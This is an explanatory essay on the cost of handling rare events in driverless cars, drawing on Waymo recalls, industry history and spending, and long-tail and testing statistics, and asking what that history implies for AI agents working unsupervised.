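# Why self-driving cars needed so much rare-event data, and what this implies for general AI models acting as agents

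## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

A driverless car is a car driven entirely by software. Engineers have worked on driverless cars for about forty years, and companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on them and gathered large private stores of data about rare events on the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs several thousand of these cars as taxis in American cities. AI companies have begun to sell agents, which are AI systems that write software, operate computers and run errands online for their users. Some people who know both fields argue that agents will need a similar development process, including gathering data on rare events, at roughly the same expense, before anyone can safely leave them to work alone.

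The cars' difficulty shows up in ordinary places. One morning in May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection in Austin, Texas. A driverless Waymo approached in the rightmost lane, stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and went ahead. A car on the cross street also entered because an officer had directed it to. The Waymo slowed to yield, and the two collided at a recorded speed of 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but at least one car was towed. This is Waymo's account, from a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). Such a filing does not settle who was at fault.

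Six months later Waymo recalled its cars over how they handle intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Such a recall is a software update, and the taxis stay on the road. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to the recall, in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer.

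A human driver would probably have managed. If a van hides the officer for three seconds, the driver assumes that the officer is still there and still in charge. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Mack Hogan explains this by saying that driving is as much a social activity as a matter of rules. People wave each other through, read faces, and work out who goes first when the lights fail. Hogan also asks how a robotaxi should respond to hand signals if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if the detour leads onto a highway where the car isn't allowed to drive.

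In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, credits drivers with two abilities that help them cope with unfamiliar situations. They understand the world well enough to extrapolate to things they have never seen. When they cannot extrapolate, they notice that something feels wrong and slow down, which gives them time to work it out. Hogan did the latter on first encountering a "rolling road block", in which a California patrol car zigzags across every lane to hold traffic back. Confused, Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. A Waymo in the same position tried to get past.

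### Edge cases and the long tail

An edge case is a rare or unusual situation that a system must still handle safely. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, gave Tech Brew a similar definition in February 2026.

Koopman prefers to define an edge case as anything under-represented in the system's training data, however common it is in the world. By this definition, a high-visibility vest is an edge case for a car whose developers kept it away from construction zones. Tech Brew treats school buses, which have repeatedly caused problems for Waymo, as too common to be edge cases, but Koopman would count them if the training data included too few. Koopman's definition is more useful to engineers, but Koopman accepts its awkward implication that every mistake a car makes is an edge case unless a part has broken. An argument about how much data rare events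 require needs the ordinary definition, in which edge cases are rare in the world.

Some rare events involve strange objects, such as the stop signs Koopman has seen at runway crossings on naval air stations, which tell drivers to give way to jet fighters. Familiar things in an unfamiliar combination are harder to plan for. For example, a car may approach a stop sign and find a person with a hand on its pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole up, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they fit together. The same is true of the officer in the intersection.

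The long tail is the large number of such situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of odd event, and each occurs once in a billion miles. A car will almost never meet any particular kind, but it will meet one of the 100,000 about every 10,000 miles. Koopman makes a related point with the Powerball lottery, where the odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338. A record of a million tickets has about one chance in 290 of containing a grand prize, so anyone who learned the game from that record would almost certainly miss its most important outcome. Severe crashes are also rare and important.

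Waymo's recall filings from the past year show some of the variety of rare events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers driving at speed in freeway construction zones. A later recall covered officers' hand signals, and another filed the same day covered closed freeway lanes.

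### Levels of automation

People often use "self-driving" for two quite different products. They usually distinguish them with a six-level scale that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014 and last revised in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The examples in the table come from SAE's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), and a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

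| Level | What the automation does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives | Lane centering |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches, ready to take over at any time | GM's Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise |
| 3 | Drives in stated conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
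| 4 | Drives in stated conditions | Nothing | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing | None exists yet |

The two levels that matter most here are Level 2 (driver assistance) and Level 4 (driverless operation). At Level 2 the human is still the driver, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. A system that makes a serious mistake every few hundred miles might be tolerable at Level 2 if the driver catches the mistakes, though IIHS warns that the monotony of watching wears down attention. The same system would be dangerous in a taxi with no driver. Moving from Level 2 to Level 4 therefore means removing the person who was handling the edge cases. Even then, Koopman points out, robotaxis still contact remote staff in uncertain situations.

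The "stated conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and other conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and a feature for one neighborhood in good weather. Edge cases still occur inside the domain, and Waymo recorded the Austin collision as one that did. But a company can redraw the domain's boundary when it can't readily fix a problem, as Waymo did after the incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight of these between October 1 and November 6, 2026 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo, which had no fix ready, took them off freeways nationwide.

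### General models and agents

A general model is an AI model trained on broad data for many tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind, and vision-language models take in images as well as text. Car companies, by contrast, mostly built systems for a single job.

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a company's email account, or a machine such as a robot arm. In *Andrej Karpathy*, a podcast interview from October 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked what agents still lacked. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, suggested thinking of an agent almost as an employee or an intern.

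The intern comparison and the automation levels both distinguish supervised from unsupervised work. An agent that waits for a person to approve each step is roughly like a driver-assistance system. An agent that works on a firm's accounts overnight, with nobody checking until morning, is closer to a driverless taxi. The claim about data and expense concerns unsupervised agents.

### The argument in four premises

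No single author has set the argument out in full. Karpathy leans on the comparison and expects agents to need about a decade of work. Patel, in the same conversation, put to Karpathy the main objections that other people raise against it. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Replacing the human driver cost tens of billions of dollars, and much of that went on rare situations.
2. The cost came from the reliability that driving demands, and not only from the weak AI of the time.
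3. General models do not carry over enough skill to a new job to avoid that cost.
4. The jobs that people give to agents resemble driving in the relevant ways.

The conclusion is that agents need comparable data and testing, specific to each task, before they can work unsupervised.

The first premise concerns how much driverless-car companies spent and what share of that went to handling rare events. Koopman puts the total at "a few tens of billions of dollars". The share is harder to establish, because the companies also paid for vehicles, sensors, maps and depots, and spending on those implies little about an agent that handles invoices.

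The premise about reliability turns on a "what if". Suppose the engineers of 2010 had been able to start with the models of 2026. If most of the bill would have vanished, then the history of the driverless car is mainly a record of how poor AI was in 2010. If most of it would have remained, the expense belongs to the task. Russell Ong, who worked on self-driving vehicles and now manages products at iMerit, is among those who stress how high the bar is. Ong told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable with 99.9% but that carmakers have learned the figure is closer to 99.997%. Ong did not say 99.997% of what. Whatever the unit, the step from one number to the other means cutting failures from 100 in 100,000 to 3, a factor of about 33. (iMerit labels edge-case data for a living, so it has an interest in a high bar.)

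The premise about reliability, which sets how reliable a system must be, is separate from the premise about carry-over, which is how close a general model already is to that standard when it starts a new task. Someone could agree that driving demands extraordinary reliability and still think that a model with broad knowledge of people, objects and customs starts most of the way to that standard.

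Driving specialists already disagree about a similar question. Koopman writes that machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly at best. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, argued in Tech Brew that the amount of data needed depends on the method. Olson estimates that rote memorization takes hundreds of millions of miles, while a system that can reason about how people behave needs far less. Olson's example is a 16-year-old who, after six hours of driver's education, can reason through a situation that no lesson covered. If general models can reason this way, Olson's point about cars would apply to agents too.

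Whether AI agents resemble self-driving cars depends on which features count as "relevant." A driving mistake can injure someone and can't be undone, there is often no time to stop and ask, and new situations keep arising. An agent that drafts a letter for a person to read and sign shares almost none of these features, while one that can move money or change a hospital's records shares more. The premise could well be true of only some jobs, and the conclusion would then hold only for those.

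Two terms in the conclusion also need defining. "Comparable" might mean comparable in amount, so that each new occupation needs its own tens of billions of dollars, or comparable in kind, so that each needs some edge-case data and testing, at a cost nobody yet knows. "Data and testing" covers two needs that can change independently. Training data gives a system a skill, and test results give other people grounds to rely on it. If general models turn out to carry over plenty of skill to new occupations, they will need less training data, but an employer will still have to find out whether the agent handles rare cases, which may require a great many trials.

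## How long did driverless cars take, and what did the money pay for?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a van driving itself along roads in 1986. The public could first hail a Waymo with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. In the 34 years between, engineers repeatedly built cars that drove well in demonstrations, then found that a car they could sell was still years away. These repeated delays are good historical evidence that rare situations make driving expensive to automate. The companies' accounts provide much less evidence about rare situations than the size of the sums suggests.

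### From the first demonstrations to Phoenix

In 1995 a later Carnegie Mellon vehicle, Navlab 5, crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Its software steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles, while the researchers on board worked the throttle and brake and steered for the remaining 51 miles or so. This was a major success for a research project, but a taxi company could not have used the system to replace its drivers.

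The next push came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which offered a prize for a driverless race across the Mojave Desert in 2004. No vehicle got further than about 7.4 miles along the 142-mile course. A year and a half later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. DARPA held its 2007 race in a mock town on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law around one another and human drivers, and six finished. In under four years, driverless vehicles had gone from failing in an empty desert to handling conditions much like city driving, although the mock town had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

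Google hired engineers from the leading teams and began its own project in 2009. Google's founders set the team ten 100-mile routes in California to drive without a human touching the controls, and the team had finished all ten by late 2010. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of the project's cars. He told Patel that the drive was perfect and the finished product seemed very close. The public service in Phoenix opened six years later. It covered about 50 square miles of suburban streets, where the project, by then a company called Waymo, had already run taxis with safety drivers for nearly two years.

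Karpathy calls what happens in those years the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each new nine cuts failures to a tenth and takes about as much work as the one before. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has therefore had only about a fifth of the work needed to reach 99.999%, although a passenger may think it almost finished. Tesla got through two or three nines in Karpathy's five years there, or roughly one every two years. Karpathy wasn't sure of the number, so this is a rule of thumb and not a measurement.

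The rule also doesn't specify what engineers do to add a nine. They collect and handle rare situations, but in those years much of their work was on ordinary things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, recalls a magazine article that described Google's great triumph of late 2015 as getting its cars to recognize leaves, which are hardly an edge case. By 2023, when Marcus wrote, snow and rain had also become less of a problem, while edge cases had "by no means gone away". That is roughly the order one would expect if better AI solves the common problems but not the long tail.

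When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy answered that the work started in the 1980s and still isn't finished. He won't consider it finished until driverless cars are so widespread that people don't have to get a driver's license.

### The forecasts that failed

Company leaders had expected driverless cars much sooner. Quartz (2019) collected some of their predictions. In 2016 Tesla's Elon Musk promised a hands-free drive from New York to Los Angeles within a year. Carlos Ghosn, then head of Renault and Nissan, promised self-driving cars by the end of the decade, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer expected them to provide most Lyft rides as early as 2021. Mark Fields of Ford said in 2017 that cars with no steering wheel or pedals would be on the road by 2021, at least within set areas.

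A September 2022 Reuters report, carried by Carrier Management, describes more missed deadlines. In 2018 General Motors asked the US government to approve a car without a steering wheel, brake or accelerator pedal, which it planned to add to its taxi fleet in 2019. In 2022 the company hoped to start building the car in 2023. Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020. In June 2022 he admitted that the problem was "way harder than I originally thought, by far", but said Tesla could solve it that year.

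Waymo's plans were just as inaccurate. In 2018 it made deals for up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar and up to 62,000 minivans from Fiat Chrysler. Eight years later, its whole fleet was 4,488 vehicles, according to the November 2026 recall.

Most of these people had a share price to support or investors to attract, so some of the error was salesmanship. But Karpathy had no such reason to be optimistic when he rode in a friend's car in Palo Alto, and he still made the same mistake. A good ride shows a passenger how the car handles whatever happens on that ride, but almost nothing about how it would handle a situation that comes up once in 10,000 miles.

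Rare events don't account for every delay. A Bloomberg Businessweek article from October 2022, excerpted in Hot Air (2022), reported that the companies were still putting enormous resources into left turns. Cruise, the robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had just recalled its cars because one had crashed while turning left in San Francisco, injuring two people. US regulators said the software could "incorrectly predict" where an oncoming vehicle would go. Cruise described the scenario as unusual and said it would not recur after the software update. Left turns are common, but the particular combination of movements that led to this crash may well have been rare. Whether such a failure counts as common or rare depends on how finely one describes it, and that choice will affect how the spending is divided between the two.

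### The closures

By 2022 investors were losing patience. Venture investment in self-driving startups fell to $958 million in the second quarter, according to PitchBook figures in the Reuters report. Uber and Lyft had already sold their self-driving units. Mike Wagner, whose company Edge Case Research helps developers assess risk, told Reuters that companies that didn't succeed within two years were "not going to exist anymore".

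Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed about a month later, in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its effort to driver assistance. A year after the date Fields had given, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

Cruise survived longer, and in August 2023 California let it and Waymo run paid driverless taxis across San Francisco at all hours. On the night of October 2, a human driver there struck a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and then dragged her, leaving her critically injured (CleanTechnica, 2024).

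Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. The car had stopped after hitting the woman, but its software misread the crash as a side collision. It was designed to pull over after a side collision, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. Pulling over is reasonable after many collisions, but it was terrible here because the car had failed to detect that the woman was under it, which a human driver would have checked.

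California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* links that suspension to the later shutdown. The crash was only part of the reason. State officials also accused Cruise of withholding what it knew about the dragging, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Cruise's collapse is therefore not a clear example of an edge case ruining a company, because an honest company might have kept its permits or got them back sooner.

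In 2024 Cruise went back to supervised driving in Phoenix, then in Dallas and Houston. That December GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxi development, citing the considerable time and resources the work still needed (GM, 2024). The announcement was a surprise because GM's executives had kept saying the robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024). GM moved Cruise's engineers to the team behind Super Cruise, its Level 2 system, whose users were driving over 10 million miles a month.

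GM and Ford each paid for years of work on Level 4, then retreated to Level 2 driver assistance, which they could already sell. Both had concluded that finishing a driverless car would cost more than they were willing to pay.

### Who runs driverless taxis now

Waymo kept going, adding cities slowly at first and then quickly. More than five years after the Phoenix opening, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) listed six US metropolitan areas, with more than 400,000 rides a week and 15 million rides in 2025. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 at the start of September. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) put the total at 15 by the end of October, with another 15 US cities "up next".

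That pace suggests that most of what the software learned in the early cities carries over to later ones, but Waymo still has to repeat some work in each new place. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo must map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel before it can open there. Waymo also lets riders in gradually. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, it carried hundreds of thousands of riders before opening the service to everyone on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The company also still expands more slowly than it forecasts. In February it said it was preparing for more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo, and by the end of October it had added about nine.

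Tesla is much further behind but growing fast. It started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. According to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, it announced on September 3, 2026 that its robotaxis had passed a million miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July. On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether this included supervised driving. If it didn't, the cars must have averaged roughly six times as many miles a week since September as in August. A larger fleet and a looser way of counting miles could each explain some of that increase.

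A crowd-sourced tracker puts Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, including some two-seat Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Musk declared victory in October after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally.

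China has several driverless services too. The largest, Baidu's Apollo Go, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in its busiest week of October 2025, when Waymo was operating on a similar scale. Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid driverless taxis in Chinese cities, and WeRide operates in Abu Dhabi as well.

### What the companies spent

The early demonstrations cost little compared with what followed. Google's project spent about $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015, according to a figure disclosed in Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit against Uber. That sum covered the ten 100-mile routes, the Palo Alto ride and the work involving leaves.

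Waymo began taking outside money in 2020, when it raised $3 billion. It raised another $2.5 billion in 2021 and $5.6 billion in October 2024 (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024, *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others*). In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier (Liedtke, 2026, *Google raises another $16 billion for self-driving taxi unit Waymo*). The four rounds total about $27 billion. Waymo also took out its first loan, of $5 billion, in October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*).

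Some of this is not strictly outside money, because Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, was to supply $13 billion of the latest $16 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Some of the money also has not yet been spent.

Adding Alphabet's losses to the funding rounds would count some money twice, because money that Alphabet puts into Waymo appears again as a loss once Waymo spends it. The losses also cover more than Waymo, which Alphabet reports inside a division called Other Bets, along with several unrelated businesses. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* gives the division's operating loss as $4.4 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Hong reports, it lost another $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million. One can infer little about Waymo from the whole division's results, since Other Bets'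 revenue fell 7% in 2025 while Waymo's rides more than tripled.

About $10 billion went into Cruise, a robotaxi service that no longer exists, but sources seem to conflict on how much GM invested. Lincoln Daily News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* uses GM's filings to report that GM bought control for $581 million in 2016 and invested $2.4 billion, and that Cruise then lost more than $10 billion on revenue of less than $500 million. CleanTechnica reports that GM invested at least $10 billion. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure counts Cruise's losses as GM's investment, although Honda, SoftBank and Microsoft also put in money. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping, and GM (2025) recorded a final charge of $0.5 billion for the decision.

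Other companies give only scattered figures. Amazon paid $1.3 billion for the robotaxi startup Zoox in 2020, not counting what it has spent on Zoox since. Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit and now runs driverless trucks in Texas, had a net loss of about $750 million in 2024.

The Businessweek article cites a McKinsey estimate that investors had bet about $100 billion on the whole industry by 2022, and Marcus uses a similar number. Koopman's "few tens of billions" is much lower. The estimates don't necessarily conflict, since they may cover different companies and money bet isn't the same as money spent. Still, the total could be off by a factor of three.

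An industry total is also a poor guide to what one working system costs. Cruise, Argo, Waymo and the other companies each paid separately to learn many of the same things, and most of them failed. There is a case for counting the failures, because nobody knew in 2016 which company would succeed. But for a firm estimating the cost of building one reliable agent, the amount one successful company spent is a better guide.

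### How much of it went on data?

The 2022 Reuters report gives no figure for spending on data, so it does not support the premise that driverless cars needed "tens of billions of dollars of edge-case data". It uses the phrase "tens of billions" twice, for different things. In the opening line, it is the total number of dollars that self-driving startups had raised. Later, James Routh of the vehicle-testing company AB Dynamics uses it for the number of edge cases a car might meet. A hurried reader could easily combine the two.

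The money certainly paid for a lot of other things:

| Item | What the record shows about its cost |
|---|---|
| Staff | Waymo had a single $2.1 billion pay charge in late 2025, which reflected the estimated value of its stock (Alphabet) |
| Vehicles and sensors | At an assumed $150,000 each, Waymo's 4,488 cars would cost about $670 million |
| Maps and local testing | Each new area needs mapping and test drivers (Digital Journal); no price given |
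| Computing and AI research | Alphabet books its shared AI research outside Other Bets, so the division's losses may leave out some work that helps Waymo |
| Remote staff | An extra expense (Carrier Management); no price given |
| Borrowing | Waymo's loan reportedly costs 5.25 percentage points over a benchmark rate (Dina), so over $260 million a year |
| Failed companies | More than $10 billion in losses at Cruise; $2.7 billion written off by Ford for Argo |
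| Data | No separate figure in any of the sums above |

The pay charge is the only Waymo cost that Alphabet singles out in discussing its 2025 results, and it made up 28% of the Other Bets loss for the year. The charge rose because Waymo's stock had become more valuable, and it did not improve the cars' driving. Alphabet recorded most of it under research and development, which could mislead anyone who uses that heading as a rough measure of spending on data and engineering.

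Even with full access to the companies' accounts, an accountant would struggle to work out how much they spent on data. A Waymo ride across Austin earns a fare, tests the software and records any unusual events along the way, and any division of its cost among those three purposes would be a matter of convention.

Waymo took ten years to cover its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and about one more year for the next 10 million, according to Kothari. Suppose, as a rough guess, that each of those 20 million miles, driven before there were many fares, cost $20 for the car, the fuel and the test drivers. The total would be $400 million, and even at $100 a mile it would be only $2 billion. Finding the rare moments in the recordings, labeling them, rebuilding them in simulation and fixing the software probably costs far more than the driving. If so, most of the money goes to engineers'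 pay rather than to buying a huge stock of data.

The premise is easier to defend if it covers all the work on rare situations, including salaries and testing, and not only data. If Google's cars could already drive around Palo Alto without a mistake in 2014, then most of the engineering between that ride and the Phoenix opening must have gone into handling things that did not happen on the ride. Rare situations could then account for a large part of what Waymo spent up to 2020. This argument is reasonable, and the march of nines supports it. Its weakness is that the same engineers were also building cheaper sensors and replacing old software with newer kinds of AI, which the cars needed on ordinary days too.

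About two-thirds of the $32 billion that Waymo has raised or borrowed since the start of 2020 arrived in 2026, more than five years after it first carried the public without a driver. Waymo says this money is for expansion. The company will learn from the rare events its growing fleet meets, but it is mostly paying to run a taxi business in many more places. Karpathy made a similar point to Patel in 2025, saying that Waymo's cars were still uneconomical because of the capital they tie up and the cost of running and maintaining them.

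Pony.ai provides a rough comparison from outside the United States. It had raised only about $1.3 billion in private funding before it listed its shares in November 2024, when it was already running driverless taxis in parts of several Chinese cities. Engineers' wages are lower in China, and Google had already shown that driverless cars could work. Pony.ai has also needed more money since then, as its fleet has grown. Still, developing its first driverless taxis cost roughly what Google's project had spent by 2015, far less than $100 billion.

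## Why do rare situations take so much driving to learn and to test?

Driverless cars need a lot of driving both to learn about rare situations and to show that they seldom fail. The amount needed for learning depends on how many kinds of situation there are and how much learning one kind helps with others, while the amount needed for testing depends mostly on how rare the failures are.

### Meeting each situation for the first time

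Suppose a fleet logs every event its cars have to handle, and engineers sort the events into types, numbered from the most common (k = 1) to the rarest. If type k occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/kᵃ, the exponent a, which must be above 1, sets how quickly the frequencies fall. With a = 2, the tenth type is 100 times rarer than the most common one. With a = 1.5, it is only about 32 times rarer, so unusual events make up more of the driving.

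After n events, the log probably contains every type with a frequency above 1/n and lacks most of the rarer ones. Since frequency falls as 1/kᵃ, the cutoff comes at about type number n^(1/a). All the types beyond some number K together make up a share of events proportional to 1/K^(a − 1). Putting n^(1/a) in place of K gives the result:

share of events of a type never yet seen ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a))

With a = 2, the unseen share falls as one over the square root of n, so a tenfold cut takes 100 times as many events. With a = 1.5 it falls as one over the cube root, and a tenfold cut takes 1,000 times as many. Working out the constants gives these shares:

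| Events logged | Unseen share, a = 2 | Unseen share, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 0.9% |
| 10 million | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.002% | 0.09% |

These values of a are illustrations, not measurements of real roads. A developer can estimate the unseen share without knowing a by dividing the number of types that appear exactly once in the log by the number of events. This is called the Good-Turing estimate. If a log of 10,000 events has 70 types that appear only once, about 0.7% of future events will be of a type that isn't in the log.

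To see why, we can remove a random event from the log and treat it as the next event on the road. Its type will be missing from the rest of the log only if that type appeared just once, and the chance of picking such an event is 70 in 10,000.

The estimate holds only for driving like that in the log, so a log from Phoenix is little use for estimating what happens in snow. As with Cruise's left-turn crash, the result depends on how finely the engineers sort events. Narrowing the types can raise the share of events that count as new from almost none to almost all. The estimate also counts a harmless new event, such as meeting an odd parade float, the same as a deadly one.

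### When one lesson covers many situations

The formula's weak point is that it treats every type of situation as a separate lesson. It assumes that a car that has learned to stop for a fire truck parked in traffic must learn from scratch to stop for a parked school bus, although much the same behavior would cover both. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair as its main example. It describes a driving system that was in a fatal crash with a parked fire truck in 2023 and a crash with a parked school bus in 2025. The researchers, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, found no reports of more fire-truck crashes and infer that the developer had fixed only that case. This is weak evidence, since such crashes are rare even without a fix.

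Suppose a car can't yet handle 1,000 equally common situations. Each round brings up one of them at random, and if the car still can't handle it, the engineers have a 50% chance of fixing it. The first fix takes two rounds on average, but the last takes 2,000, because nearly every round brings up a situation the car can already handle. Fixing all 1,000 takes about 15,000 rounds.

Now suppose the situations fall into 100 groups of ten, with one shared cause per group, and the engineers try to fix a whole group at once. Even if they succeed only a quarter of the time, they finish in about 2,100 rounds. This assumes the groups exist and the engineers can recognize them.

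Grouping also helps in the long-tail formula, but the gain is one-time. If each lesson covers 100 types of about the same rarity, the effect is the same as having 100 times the data. At a = 2, this cuts the unseen share tenfold, but the next tenfold cut still takes 100 times as many events. To do better, a driver has to apply lessons from common situations to rare ones.

People handle unfamiliar situations all the time. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something about the scene felt risky. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that Koopman couldn't see. Driving between them would have snagged the leash. Koopman didn't need earlier examples of invisible leashes to slow down, so a situation the driver has never encountered doesn't have to lead to a failure.

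Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, engineers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University, make a similar point about training in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). They observe that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours. The formula describes a learner with no common sense, so how well it fits a general model depends on how much that model carries over from its earlier training.

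The formula is too optimistic in other ways, because it assumes a fixed list of types and perfect learning from a single example. Koopman considers the list endless for practical purposes, and it keeps changing. Local customs and events add to it, such as the chairs that some residents put out to hold a parking space, or the chaos outside a school on the first day of term.

Retraining may not work either. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that unwanted behavior is hard to remove with end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole job of driving, but says the cause is still unknown.

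Koopman therefore asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the risk from the rest. He says this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He doesn't count Waymo's current service as success, because its cars still rely on remote staff for some of the hard cases.

### Learning from data that is nearly all ordinary

A rare event is hard to learn from when the useful moment is one among a million ordinary ones. Liu and Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity". They argue that even a single kind of crash is hard to learn from if it is rare enough, so the problem doesn't depend on whether the events form a long tail.

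Rare situations take so much driving to learn because of how neural networks are trained. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would adjust the network, and applies the average adjustment. Suppose only one example in a million contains useful information about safety. The other 999,999 contribute nothing useful on average, but each adds some random variation, and together they obscure the useful example's effect.

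Liu and Feng prove that discarding the ordinary examples leaves the expected adjustment unchanged and cuts its variance, a measure of random scatter, by a factor of at least a million. A developer using unsorted data would therefore need at least a million times as many examples to get an equally precise adjustment.

The proof assumes that ordinary examples cancel out exactly and that they vary as much as the critical ones. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold roughly, mainly at the start of training, so the factor of a million doesn't measure what happens in practice. They also measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so when they say variance grows "exponentially" with rarity, they mean only that an event ten times rarer brings ten times the variance.

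Liu and Feng report that standard methods for training on imbalanced data can handle ratios of common to rare examples of up to about 1,000 to 1, but in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. The problem gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

Sorting the data is the obvious remedy, but it requires deciding which moments matter. In a 2022 draft of the paper, Liu and Feng warn against keeping only crashes, because a network also needs near misses to learn which actions get a car out of trouble. Much of a crash recording may also be ordinary driving from before anything went wrong.

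### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Developers usually judge AI models by their average score on a benchmark. Vance argues in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) that this is the wrong measure for driving, where the worst mistakes matter most. On a well-known test of reading handwritten digits, the best models get about 99.9% right. The test can't measure accuracy much beyond that, because it has only 10,000 images and some are ambiguous.

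Vance estimates that American drivers make one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, based on one death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. The text-generating model that Vance uses as an example of very reliable AI failed about three times in 100,000.

Some readers of the essay objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, since they can correct most mistakes with the next decision. Others gave some of the credit to the engineers who design forgiving roads and cars. These objections weaken the comparison between people and AI models, but a model with a high average score can still fail disastrously in rare cases.

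To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than λ times per mile, testers need about 3/λ miles of driving without a failure. A car that fails λ times per mile on average has a (1 − λ)ⁿ chance of driving n miles without a failure, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. The test must be long enough that such a car would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives n ≈ 2.996/λ.

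By the rule of three, n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If a model read all 10,000 digits correctly, that would show only that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

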